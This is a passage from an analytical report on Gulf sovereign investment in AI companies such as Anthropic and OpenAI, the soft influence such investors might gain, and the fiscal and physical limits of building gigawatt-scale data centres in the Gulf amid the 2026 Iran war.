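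He first estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He then distinguished accepting investment from building data centres in the region. Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the Gulf because a government with the hardware on its soil might use it for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. A shareholder would get profits but not chips or models.

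Amodei also argued that Anthropic had wanted a rule to bind every company, because without one, each developer would gain by going further with Gulf governments than its rivals had. The rule had failed and rivals were going ahead, so he thought holding back alone would weaken Anthropic without stopping anyone. He saw no contradiction in calling for a ban on something and then reluctantly doing it once the ban had failed.

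The obvious charge against Amodei was hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with his earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a retreat from the ethical commitments on which former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Amodei answered the narrow version of this charge with his argument about a failed ban, which has the same form as the argument that a person can consistently support a tax increase and still pay only the tax the law requires.

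A harder objection is that the argument has no clear limit. If rivals' behaviour justifies taking the money, it might later justify building the data centres too. Amodei answered that Anthropic would see how much it could raise without agreeing to anything else, and would refuse if investors asked for more. Outsiders have little means of checking whether it keeps that promise.

Critics can also ask whether Anthropic needed the money. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion by the time of the S-1 and still had $131 billion on hand, so it could surely have managed without one or two investors. But when Amodei wrote, investors had last valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and he could not have known how easily it would raise money a year later. The amount each Gulf fund invested is also secret, so it is impossible to say how much money Anthropic would have lost by refusing them.

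QIA invested within two months of the memo. MGX co-led the February 2026 round, and both funds joined the $65 billion round in May. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers QIA's investment. MGX then presented its own investment as support for safety research as well as computing capacity.

After Anthropic listed in November 2026, much of its original policy became unworkable. It could influence who received shares in the offering, but it cannot vet everyone who buys on Nasdaq. The Saudi fund it turned away in 2024 can now buy Class A shares through a broker.

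### Influence without votes

The memo also contains the best-known argument that Gulf investors could gain influence without votes. Amodei, who wanted their money, warned that the unspoken promise of investing in future rounds could give them some "soft power" and make later requests harder to refuse. A company that expects to need more funding may avoid annoying investors who could provide it, even if they never ask for anything.

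How much this matters depends on how badly the company needs the money. Anthropic now needs it less than almost any rival. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. The proceeds and the cash that Mowshowitz counted would together cover those payments about three and a half times over. Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion over many years, so the need could return. But Bloomberg reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered to the public, and with that much demand, no single fund has much leverage over the company.

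OpenAI is more exposed. Phenomenal World cites reports that Altman had been trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026, and a group of UAE investors was expected to supply the largest part of the autumn round. OpenAI accepted a lower price in that round, but investors everywhere bargain over price, and this concession doesn't show that OpenAI changed a product or a policy to please Abu Dhabi.

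Data-centre contracts are a more plausible source of influence, because the same people run the state's AI investments and its data-centre companies. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which buys OpenAI's shares, and G42, which is building Stargate UAE, so a dispute with G42 over a data centre would also put OpenAI at odds with the chairman of one of its largest investors. MGX was named as a backer of OpenAI's American Stargate project four months before OpenAI announced its data centre in Abu Dhabi. In Saudi Arabia the partnership came before the investment. Humain and xAI announced their partnership in November 2025, and Humain invested $3 billion within months. The timing suggests that the investments and data centres were negotiated together, but cheap electricity and a willing customer would explain the data centres just as well.

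Anthropic's American suppliers have a firmer kind of leverage. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom accepts notes in place of chip rent, and the interest rate on them rises from 9% to 13% during a breach. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Rijo lists financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none with a Gulf fund. A Gulf state that became a major landlord to an AI company could gain similar leverage, even without owning shares.

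Government purchasing is the weakest of the three channels for now. The value of the public-sector agreements that Lee reported from Abu Dhabi is unknown. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September 2026, so even a $500 million contract would add only 1%.

Good evidence of influence would be a side agreement with non-financial conditions, or an internal message giving an investor's likely reaction as the reason for a decision. No such agreement or message has become public. It would also be suspicious if a chatbot became unusually gentle about one Gulf government, or if a company dropped its objections to Gulf data centres after taking the money while similar companies without Gulf investors kept theirs. That last comparison is difficult because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all taken Gulf money. Google, which can pay for much of its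 AI work from its own profits, is nearly the only other large American developer to compare them with.

Anthropic's own statements are a partial test of whether a stake buys influence over what the company says. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei still listed large data centres in undemocratic countries as a danger, because governments could seize them. He wrote this after QIA had invested and shortly before MGX co-led a round, so Gulf money had not stopped him from raising the concern. He did rank the danger well below the one from China, and he sounded calmer than in the memo. The investments might explain the calmer tone, but so might the difference between a public essay and a message to worried staff.

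## Can oil and gas income pay for a place at the frontier?

The Gulf funds bought their AI shares a few billion dollars at a time, which their states can usually afford. Computing capacity costs far more. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the price of one gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion. At the midpoint of $40 billion, the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cost about $200 billion, and the 3 gigawatts that Saudi Arabia's Humain wants by 2030 would cost about $120 billion.

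### A gigawatt measured in barrels

At $70 a barrel, a state has to sell about 570 million barrels to take in $40 billion, or 1.6 million barrels a day for a year. Oil now costs more than that. AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) gives a price of $95.43 on 2 December for Brent, the international benchmark.

| Oil price | Barrels sold to raise $40bn | Per day for a year | Per day if each barrel costs $10 to produce |
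|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 571 million | 1.57 million | 1.83 million |
| $95.43 | 419 million | 1.15 million | 1.28 million |

The last column is a better guide to the money available because it counts only the resource rent, but it still overstates the amount. Gulf countries sell some of their oil at home, often at low prices, and foreign partners own part of some fields. Above all, governments have already promised most of the money to employees, pensioners, contractors and lenders.

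MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia produced an average of 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2026, when oil averaged $88.70 a barrel. A full year at that rate and price would be worth $256 billion. 刘's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026) reports that the government expects total revenue of 1,191 billion riyals for the year, of which about 397 billion is tax. That leaves at most 794 billion riyals ($212 billion) from oil, since the remainder also includes some fees and investment income. Spending was about $383 billion, so the kingdom had to find another $65 billion beyond all its revenue.

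### Income, budgets and break-even prices

The usual measure of this pressure is the fiscal break-even price, the oil price at which a government's budget balances. FXStreet (2025) put Saudi Arabia's at an estimated $94, and Nasser Saidi's *Weekly Economic Commentary 4 May 2026* (2026) puts the UAE's at close to $45. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated Qatar's to be in the $40s. An S&P analyst quoted in Alagos's *Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook* (2026) also places Qatar at the low end with the UAE.

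Oil income is harder to estimate for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia, because Abu Dhabi collects most of it and little of it appears in the federal budget. Before the war, the UAE pumped a little over 3 million barrels of crude a day, worth roughly $80 billion a year at $70 a barrel. Qatar's 2025 budget assumed about $42 billion in oil and gas revenue.

| State | Yearly oil and gas income | Latest budget balance | Break-even price |
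|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | at most $212bn (2026) | deficit of $65bn, or 4.9% of GDP (2026) | $94 (2025 estimate) |
| UAE | roughly $80bn (pre-war crude output at $70, before costs) | surplus (third quarter of 2025) | about $45 (2026 estimate) |
| Qatar | about $42bn (2025 budget) | deficit of 5% of GDP (first quarter of 2026) | in the forties (pre-war estimate) |

A break-even price depends on how much oil a country sells and how much its government spends, so it can change quickly. The Saudi deficit in 2026 equals about $23 per barrel produced. Adding that to the average price of $88.70 suggests a break-even price of at least $111 for the year, and more if the treasury would have received only part of each extra dollar. This estimate excludes PIF's own spending on domestic projects, which is not in the budget.

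The UAE has more money to spare. At $70 a barrel, each million barrels a day brings in about $9 billion a year more than the budget needs, assuming that the $45 break-even estimate is right and the state receives the whole difference. Three million barrels a day would leave $27 billion, enough for about two-thirds of a gigawatt each year. At the December price and with normal exports, the surplus would be $55 billion.

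The largest American technology companies are spending far more. In February 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together with Microsoft, they were on course to spend roughly $650 billion. Not all of that was for AI, and the final figures may be higher.

The three states' combined oil and gas income is about $335 billion, counting the UAE's before costs. Even if they spent all of it on data centres and none on public services or defence, they would spend only about half as much as the four companies. Amazon alone planned to spend nearly as much as the maximum Saudi Arabia could have earned from oil.

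Soliman writes that no other class of investor pays $30 billion to $50 billion for a single gigawatt. That may be true of outside investors, but the companies' $650 billion a year would buy about 16 gigawatts annually at his prices. Customers replenish that money by paying for the cloud services that the new data centres provide. A Gulf treasury earns no comparable income from its data centres until they have tenants.

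Staying at the frontier also requires repeated spending. Suppose chips and related equipment make up $24 billion of a $40 billion site and need replacing after five years. Keeping the site current would then cost almost $5 billion a year, not counting electricity. Oil income can cover that for a gigawatt or two, but the leading companies are adding many gigawatts each year.

However, a state doesn't have to pay the whole price. If lenders covered 70% of a $40 billion site, the owners would need $12 billion, which several investors could share. Soliman says that in many of their agreements with hyperscalers, Gulf states provide the project capital to reduce the American companies' risk. In those projects, borrowing and rent determine how much a state can build with its oil money.

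### The year the strait closed

The US-Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and soon interrupted Gulf oil and gas income. Most Gulf oil and all of Qatar's shipped gas leave through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage beside Iran. By mid-April traffic had almost stopped, and attacks and precautionary shutdowns had cut output by an estimated 13 million barrels a day, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). Brent crude peaked at $118 a barrel, fell after the April ceasefire, and was back at $110 in mid-May amid new attacks.

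High prices helped only the states that could still export. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and the UAE has one to Fujairah, outside the strait. Kuwait and Qatar have no such route.

**Saudi Arabia** lost a large part of its output but kept most of its income. FocusEconomics' *Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that production fell to 6.77 million barrels a day in April, the lowest since the Gulf War of 1990. Output over the first nine months was 15% lower than a year earlier, so prices had to be about 18% higher for the kingdom to earn as much from its oil. Prices rose by more than that, and government revenue was 3.7% above budget.

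The deficit grew because of spending. MEED attributes an overrun of 123 billion riyals ($33 billion) to food stockpiles, support for public service companies and faster military purchases. MUFG, a Japanese bank, puts the first-quarter deficit at 125.7 billion riyals, about half of the full-year figure. That quarter looked worse than the year as a whole because Aramco's higher profits reached the treasury only later, when the company paid its tax.

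The war does not explain the whole Saudi deficit. The deficit was larger in 2025, at 277 billion riyals, than in 2026, at 245 billion, according to Kumar (2026), in *Saudi Arabia records largest budget deficit since Covid*. Before the war, Gulf Times reported that Bank of America expected a 2026 deficit of about 5% of GDP and Goldman Sachs expected 6%. The latest estimate, 4.9%, is close to those forecasts.

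**The UAE's** exports suffered less damage, although Iran attacked the country repeatedly. In April it was the only Gulf state whose oil output rose, though only slightly, according to Alexander (2026) in *GULF WEEKLY*, a newsletter on Gulf economies. The government decided to expand its bypass pipeline. It also left OPEC+, the group of oil producers that sets output limits, so it can sell as much as it can ship.

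Qatar had the worst combination, since it relies on liquefied natural gas and had no other way to ship it. A low break-even price is little help when a country cannot deliver its gas. S&P expected Qatar's LNG exports to fall by 40% in 2026 (*GULF WEEKLY*, 8 May), and the country's first-quarter deficit reached 5% of GDP (Alexander 2026, *GULF WEEKLY*, 29 May).

**Kuwait** also had to shut in production. Its oil output fell 53% from February to March, according to OPEC data reported by Alexander (2026).

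American and Iranian officials agreed in June to end hostilities and reopen the strait, and the oil price fell on the news (Swagath, 2026, *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*). Shipping recovered only partly, and Gulf oil exports in November were still above 80% of their pre-war level but slightly lower than in October (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*). Five tankers struck mines on 30 November and 1 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026).

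The IMF's October outlook forecasts that the combined economy of the six Gulf states will shrink by 4.8% in 2026 and grow by 9.1% in 2027 (Salman, 2026, *From war shock to comeback*). The 2027 forecast depends on the fighting ending (Nagraj, 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*), which had not happened by late November. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) describes Houthi missile and drone attacks from Yemen on targets inside Saudi Arabia, and an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial centre on the day the cabinet approved the budget.

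Peace would not necessarily make Saudi Arabia richer. Analysts at the bank ING expect an oil surplus in 2027, and the IMF expects the price to fall towards $70 a barrel by 2031. If the kingdom returned to producing 9.3 million barrels a day and the price were $70, its output would be worth $238 billion a year, about 7% less than at 2026's lower volumes and higher prices.

### Borrowing, cutting and selling

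Gulf governments covered their shortfalls mainly by borrowing. Saudi Arabia borrowed $40 billion in the first quarter, more than half of it through private sales of debt at home. PIF sold a record $7 billion of bonds in May. Kuwait and Abu Dhabi placed $4.5 billion of bonds privately in a single week in April. Abu Dhabi has huge savings, but a government with a strong credit rating may prefer borrowing to selling investments in a bad market.

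Saudi Arabia kept its reserves for the same reason. The finance minister said in November that the country had no need to draw on them, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026), and the government expects its deposits at the central bank to stay at about $106 billion in 2027. Keeping the reserves means borrowing more, and the government expects to owe 1.92 trillion riyals ($512 billion), or 35.9% of GDP, by the end of 2027. Many rich countries owe far more, but Saudi financing costs are due to rise by 31% in one year. About nine-tenths of the debt carries fixed interest rates, so the increase comes largely from new loans and refinancing.

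None of the Gulf funds is known to have sold an AI stake to cover a budget shortfall. QIA and MGX kept buying stakes in AI companies after the war began, and QIA did so even while Qatar's gas exports were badly disrupted. The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with QIA would go ahead. Gulf officials had told Soliman in the spring that they would not slow down. They had an incentive to say so, particularly after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the region, but the funds' purchases since then support their claim.

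The purchases are weaker evidence about the much larger construction plans, because a fund can buy a few billion dollars of shares from existing cash, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity requires large payments over several years. Alagos reported on an S&P podcast in which one of the agency's analysts said that a sign of a state's resilience is whether it can postpone or trim capital projects. A government's ability to delay a data centre is therefore useful from a lender's point of view, though it presumably makes the project less dependable for the AI companies hoping to rent it.

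### Abu Dhabi's savings and PIF's commitments

Income matters less to a state with enough savings. Abu Dhabi's three large funds, ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad, hold about $1.8 trillion. The emirate has somewhat more than half a million citizens, so that is roughly $3 million for each citizen. Saudi Arabia's PIF holds $910 billion, or about $45,000 for each of roughly 20 million Saudis.

These rough figures show how many other claims each fund faces, though neither government plans to share out the money. If Abu Dhabi's funds earned 5% a year, they would make about $92 billion, enough on paper to pay for two gigawatts without touching the original savings. Much of that return would come from rising asset prices, though, so the funds would have to sell assets to spend it. The whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about 11% of their assets.

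PIF has to build a new economy as well as save money. It has invested in new cities, tourist resorts, housing, airlines, football and mining, and many of these projects need years more funding before they earn anything. The 2027 state budget also funds some of the largest projects. The government's entire capital budget for that year is $47.5 billion, which would pay for little more than one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity.

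PIF was short of free cash before the war. In 2025 it ordered spending cuts of at least 20% at more than 100 of its companies, according to the business publication AGBI, in a report carried by MEXC. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 moves from rapid growth to what Deloitte's *MEcon* (2026) calls "sustained value creation". In the spring PIF confirmed that it would stop funding LIV Golf, a tournament series that had cost it $5 billion (GlobalSource Partners' *GULF WEEKLY*).

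Aramco dividends are one regular source of cash for PIF. The fund and its subsidiaries own about 16% of the oil company, which declared a base dividend of $21.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate PIF receives about $14 billion a year to spread across all its activities, which is roughly a third of the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity.

PIF can still find large sums for deals it wants. It committed $34 billion in cash and shares to buying the video-game company Electronic Arts, according to Alexander (2025) in *GULF WEEKLY*. That is more than eleven times what Humain paid for its stake in xAI. PIF's spending on AI is therefore limited partly by its priorities, which have not always put AI first.

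### Aramco takes 49% of Humain

Aramco has more cash than PIF. Its adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $31.2 billion, up 9% on a year earlier. Al-Kinani (2026) explains in *Aramco's Q3 profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn* that the headline profit of $36.3 billion also included a gain from selling Aramco's share of a Malaysian refining and petrochemicals venture.

On 1 November 2026, PIF and Aramco announced that Aramco had taken 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets whose value the companies did not disclose. The cash goes to Humain, so PIF receives no direct payment for giving up almost half of the company, but in return it no longer has to finance Humain alone.

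The two owners signed a non-binding outline of this deal in October 2025, according to *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. That was four months before the fighting began, so the war did not cause the deal. Low oil prices were already widening the Saudi deficit when the outline was signed.

Aramco has a commercial reason to invest, since it plans to use Humain's data centres and software in its own operations. But the deal mostly shifts the cost from one part of the Saudi state to another. The government and PIF together own more than 97% of Aramco, so other shareholders bear less than 3% of the cost. If the company had paid out the $2.6 billion as a dividend instead, about $2.1 billion would have gone to the treasury and $0.4 billion to PIF.

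Aramco's $2.6 billion is much closer to the cost of what Humain is building now than to the cost of what it has announced. At $40 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for 65 megawatts. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reports that in October Humain and the chip maker Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. At the same price, 84 megawatts would cost about $3.4 billion, and Aramco's cash would cover roughly three-quarters of that.

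A year earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At the same number of chips per megawatt, they would need almost 1.9 gigawatts, which would cost about $75 billion. Aramco's contribution is 3.5% of that and about 2% of the cost of Humain's 3-gigawatt target for 2030. Aramco could pay more in later years, but each extra billion would reduce what it can pay the treasury. Most of the money will have to come from lenders, foreign partners and the customers who rent the computing capacity.

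## Should frontier data centres be built in the Gulf?

The lenders, partners and tenants who would have to pay for most of the Gulf's planned computing capacity could also build it elsewhere. Soliman gives three reasons to choose the Gulf: its governments have capital to invest, its energy is cheap, and it is close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. Other analysts add that data centres can be built quickly there. In April 2026, a month after Iranian drones hit data centres in the region, a Deutsche Bank analyst still ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth in the world for data centre development, behind Virginia and Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*.

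Gulf capital is a weak reason to build data centres in the Gulf unless the government offering it insists on a local site, because the money can also fund data centres elsewhere. MGX helped to buy Aligned's data centres in the United States, and Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that G42 had built four times as much computing capacity in America as in the UAE.

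The evidence on speed comes mainly from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a ten-country study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They estimate that before the war a developer in the UAE needed about 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips, compared with 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. UAE officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect AI projects first, whereas an American developer may have to satisfy several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. But the UAE's lead over the United States is only two months, and the fastest American projects beat both countries' averages. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

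Putting data centres closer to users reduces latency, the delay between sending a request and getting a response. Soliman puts the round trip between the Gulf and South Asian users at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Most of this gap comes from distance, so better equipment cannot remove it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 130 milliseconds to cover the 13,000 kilometres from Virginia to Mumbai and come back.

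Someone talking to a voice assistant might notice the extra delay from a distant data centre, but someone waiting ten seconds for a long answer would not. Training a model involves no users waiting for a response. Latency is therefore a better argument for ordinary regional data centres, which answer people's requests, than for a campus of several gigawatts.

Data centres in India would also be closer to Indian users than those in Abu Dhabi. India's main handicap is slow construction. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that India would overtake the United States as a location if it could build as fast as the UAE. East Africa has fewer local alternatives to the Gulf. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need roughly as much power as all of Kenya's power stations can produce, according to Syed, Silaghi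 and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*.

### Announced, built and running

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. Work began that month on its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE. The launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), said 200 megawatts would go live in 2026.

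In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that only the first 200 megawatts had a confirmed completion date. G42 was still discussing the other 4 gigawatts with American hyperscalers in October, according to Maccioni.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are a little late. Kamel (2025) gave the target in her title, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. By September 2026 Khazna, the G42 company building the site, was promising the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings meant to hold the 200 megawatts were complete. A delay of about three months is modest for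 a construction site in a country under attack.

Once a data centre's buildings are finished, the operator still has to install, connect and test the chips. Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts at the end of 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch, of undisclosed size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave an end-of-year start-up date, which left about three weeks for this work after the buildings were finished. The first 200 megawatts are built but not yet confirmed as running.

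Saudi Arabia's plans are less clear because Humain's targets vary. Soliman gives 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, a figure of 3 gigawatts by that year has also circulated, and Fattah and colleagues report plans for more than 6 gigawatts. Construction is at a much earlier stage. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

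Humain has chosen an infrastructure contractor for a separate 6-gigawatt campus and will involve it during the design stage (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). Companies often sign such contracts before agreeing on a final price. Humain's 84-megawatt programme with Nvidia has firmer demand, since 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

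The public figure for Qatar is the $20 billion that Brookfield and Qai plan to spend, which would pay for about half a gigawatt of data centre capacity.

| Project | Announced | Progress | Confirmed running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | buildings for 200 MW complete (December 2026) | none |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | 4 GW | talks with possible tenants (October 2025) | none |
| Humain at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | work begun on 100 MW (September 2026) | none |
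| Humain's larger campus | 6 GW | contractor chosen (September 2026) | none |
| Humain with Nvidia | up to 84 MW | programme announced (October 2026) | unclear |
| Qai with Brookfield | $20bn | partners still committed (May 2026) | none |

The Saudi rows may overlap, since Humain could put the Nvidia chips at one of its other sites. Just Security says that Humain received Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025 and that some government services reportedly use them, but it gives no figure in megawatts.

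The existing industry is small next to these plans. Before the war, the UAE's 35 data centres had a combined capacity of 358 megawatts, and customers were using almost all of it, according to Emirates NBD research reported by EnterpriseAM. The bank expected capacity to reach about 950 megawatts by 2028. If Stargate UAE were finished that year, it alone would exceed that total, so the bank evidently did not count on G42's schedule.

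### The sums for one gigawatt

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. If power in the Gulf costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than elsewhere, the operator saves about $263 million a year. The site costs $40 billion, or $8 billion a year when written off over five years, so the saving is about 3% of the annual write-off.

Five years is too short for the buildings, but a more careful calculation gives nearly the same result. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips last four years and that buildings, power equipment and cooling last fifteen. If chips and related equipment account for $24 billion of the $40 billion, the annual write-off is $7.1 billion, and the saving is still less than 4% of that.

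The 3-cent saving may not exist either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American price at 7.5 cents. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* gives 5 to 7 cents for industrial users in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, which would mean a saving of 0.5 to 2.5 cents. But The Next Web gives about 11 cents for Gulf markets before the war. At that price, a Gulf site would pay $307 million a year more than an American one.

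*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, compares the costs of a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and in the United States. It also finds that energy is cheaper in the United States, but estimates that total costs are about the same because construction is cheaper in the UAE. GovAI calls its estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE. If they are roughly right, American companies must have other reasons for their interest, such as subsidies, business that comes with Gulf investment, or insurance against delays at home.

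Pierre Pinson, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, told Middle East Eye that the Saudi state can choose whatever electricity price it likes, but somebody still bears the cost of a low one. A power station gets roughly 650 kilowatt-hours from a barrel of crude, so at $70 a barrel, Saudi Arabia gives up almost 11 cents of export revenue for each kilowatt-hour it generates from oil. If it sold that power to a data centre for 6 cents, it would earn less than by exporting the oil, unless it had no way to ship the oil.

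Delay can cost far more than electricity. The simplest estimate of its cost is the interest on idle money. At 6% a year, $40 billion idle for six months costs about $1.2 billion. This overstates the interest if the chips, the most expensive part, arrive at the end of construction, but it excludes the revenue the site would have earned.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues include the revenue. They estimate that a six-month delay costs an American 100-megawatt site $353 million in lifetime value, or about $3.5 billion for ten such sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the main assumptions in the paper's online edition:

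- Customers initially pay $10 an hour for each chip, and the price falls as newer chips come out.
- The chips are in paid use 70% of the time.
- Money received a year later is worth about 6% less.
- The site runs for twelve years and then has a resale value.

Over the same twelve years and at the same 6% discount rate, a saving of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about $2.2 billion today. A six-month delay would therefore cost more than cheap power could save over the site's life. If chip rents fell sharply, however, a delay would cost less and the price of electricity would matter more.

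### Gas, heat and water

The UAE generates 68% of its electricity from gas and 23% from nuclear power, according to Syed and colleagues. G42 said nuclear, solar and gas would power the campus. But the reactors already serve other customers, so assigning their output to AI would mean burning more gas elsewhere unless the country also built new plants.

A modern gas plant turns a little over half of its fuel's energy into electricity. Supplying one gigawatt all year would therefore take about 1.5 billion cubic metres of gas, and five gigawatts about 7.5 billion. The UAE produces gas but also imports it by pipeline from Qatar, so it has no large surplus to burn. The supply has also proved vulnerable. A drone attack halted operations at the UAE's Shah gas field in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

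At full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first 200 megawatts would add only about 1% to demand, which the grid can probably handle easily, but the later gigawatts would need new power stations and lines. In Saudi Arabia, data centres used 0.85% of all electricity in 2024. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues expect that share to reach between 2.8% and 11.6% by 2030, a range too wide to be of much use in grid planning.

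Heat raises the load further. Abu Dhabi can reach 50°C, and cooling systems work hardest on the afternoons when households run their air conditioning. Engineers measure the overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. A new hyperscale site may achieve 1.2, while an ordinary company's data centre in a hot climate may be at 1.8. The first would deliver 833 of every 1,000 megawatts drawn from the grid to the chips, and the second only 556. Still, a well-designed site loses little money to the heat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the loss in a hot climate at $60 million per 100 megawatts compared with Finland, about a sixth of the cost of a six-month delay.

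How much water a data centre needs depends on its cooling system. Evaporative cooling consumes up to 3 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. Syed and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the UAE would need 34.3 million litres a year with this method. Immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in a non-conducting liquid, would need 0.57 million litres, or 98% less.

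At the higher rate, a one-gigawatt site with a PUE of 1.2 would evaporate about 60 million litres a day, as much as 120,000 UAE residents use. The country has very little fresh water and gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination. Syed and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which computing needs water, desalinating that water needs energy, and producing that energy causes emissions.

Desalinating the site's water would add only slightly to its electricity demand. A modern reverse-osmosis plant needs about 4 kilowatt-hours to desalinate a cubic metre of seawater, so supplying the whole site would take about 90 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 1% of the site's own electricity use. Water therefore does not limit how much the UAE can build. Water use is a design choice, though relying on desalination makes the site dependent on coastal plants that are also exposed in a war. Carbon emissions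 are a bigger problem. At the UAE grid's current average emissions rate, one gigawatt of demand would cause about 4.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, days after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Soliman says this was the first time military action disrupted the services of a major American technology company.

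Just Security reported in late July that AWS servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported on 11 September that AWS still listed its regional services as disrupted. Amazon has described the service as degraded and advised customers to avoid the affected parts of its network, which suggests that some of the service was working.

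The conflict damaged data centres more than it disrupted their customers. The research firm DC Byte told Semafor in March that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres had been affected and that operators had rerouted the major workloads. Cloud companies are good at rerouting because they can run copies of a customer's software at several sites. But a developer training a frontier model on tens of thousands of linked chips has no spare set to move to, unless it has paid to keep one idle.

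In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. They released a video with a map of its location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. None of the published accounts describes a hit on the campus, and satellite images showed construction continuing.

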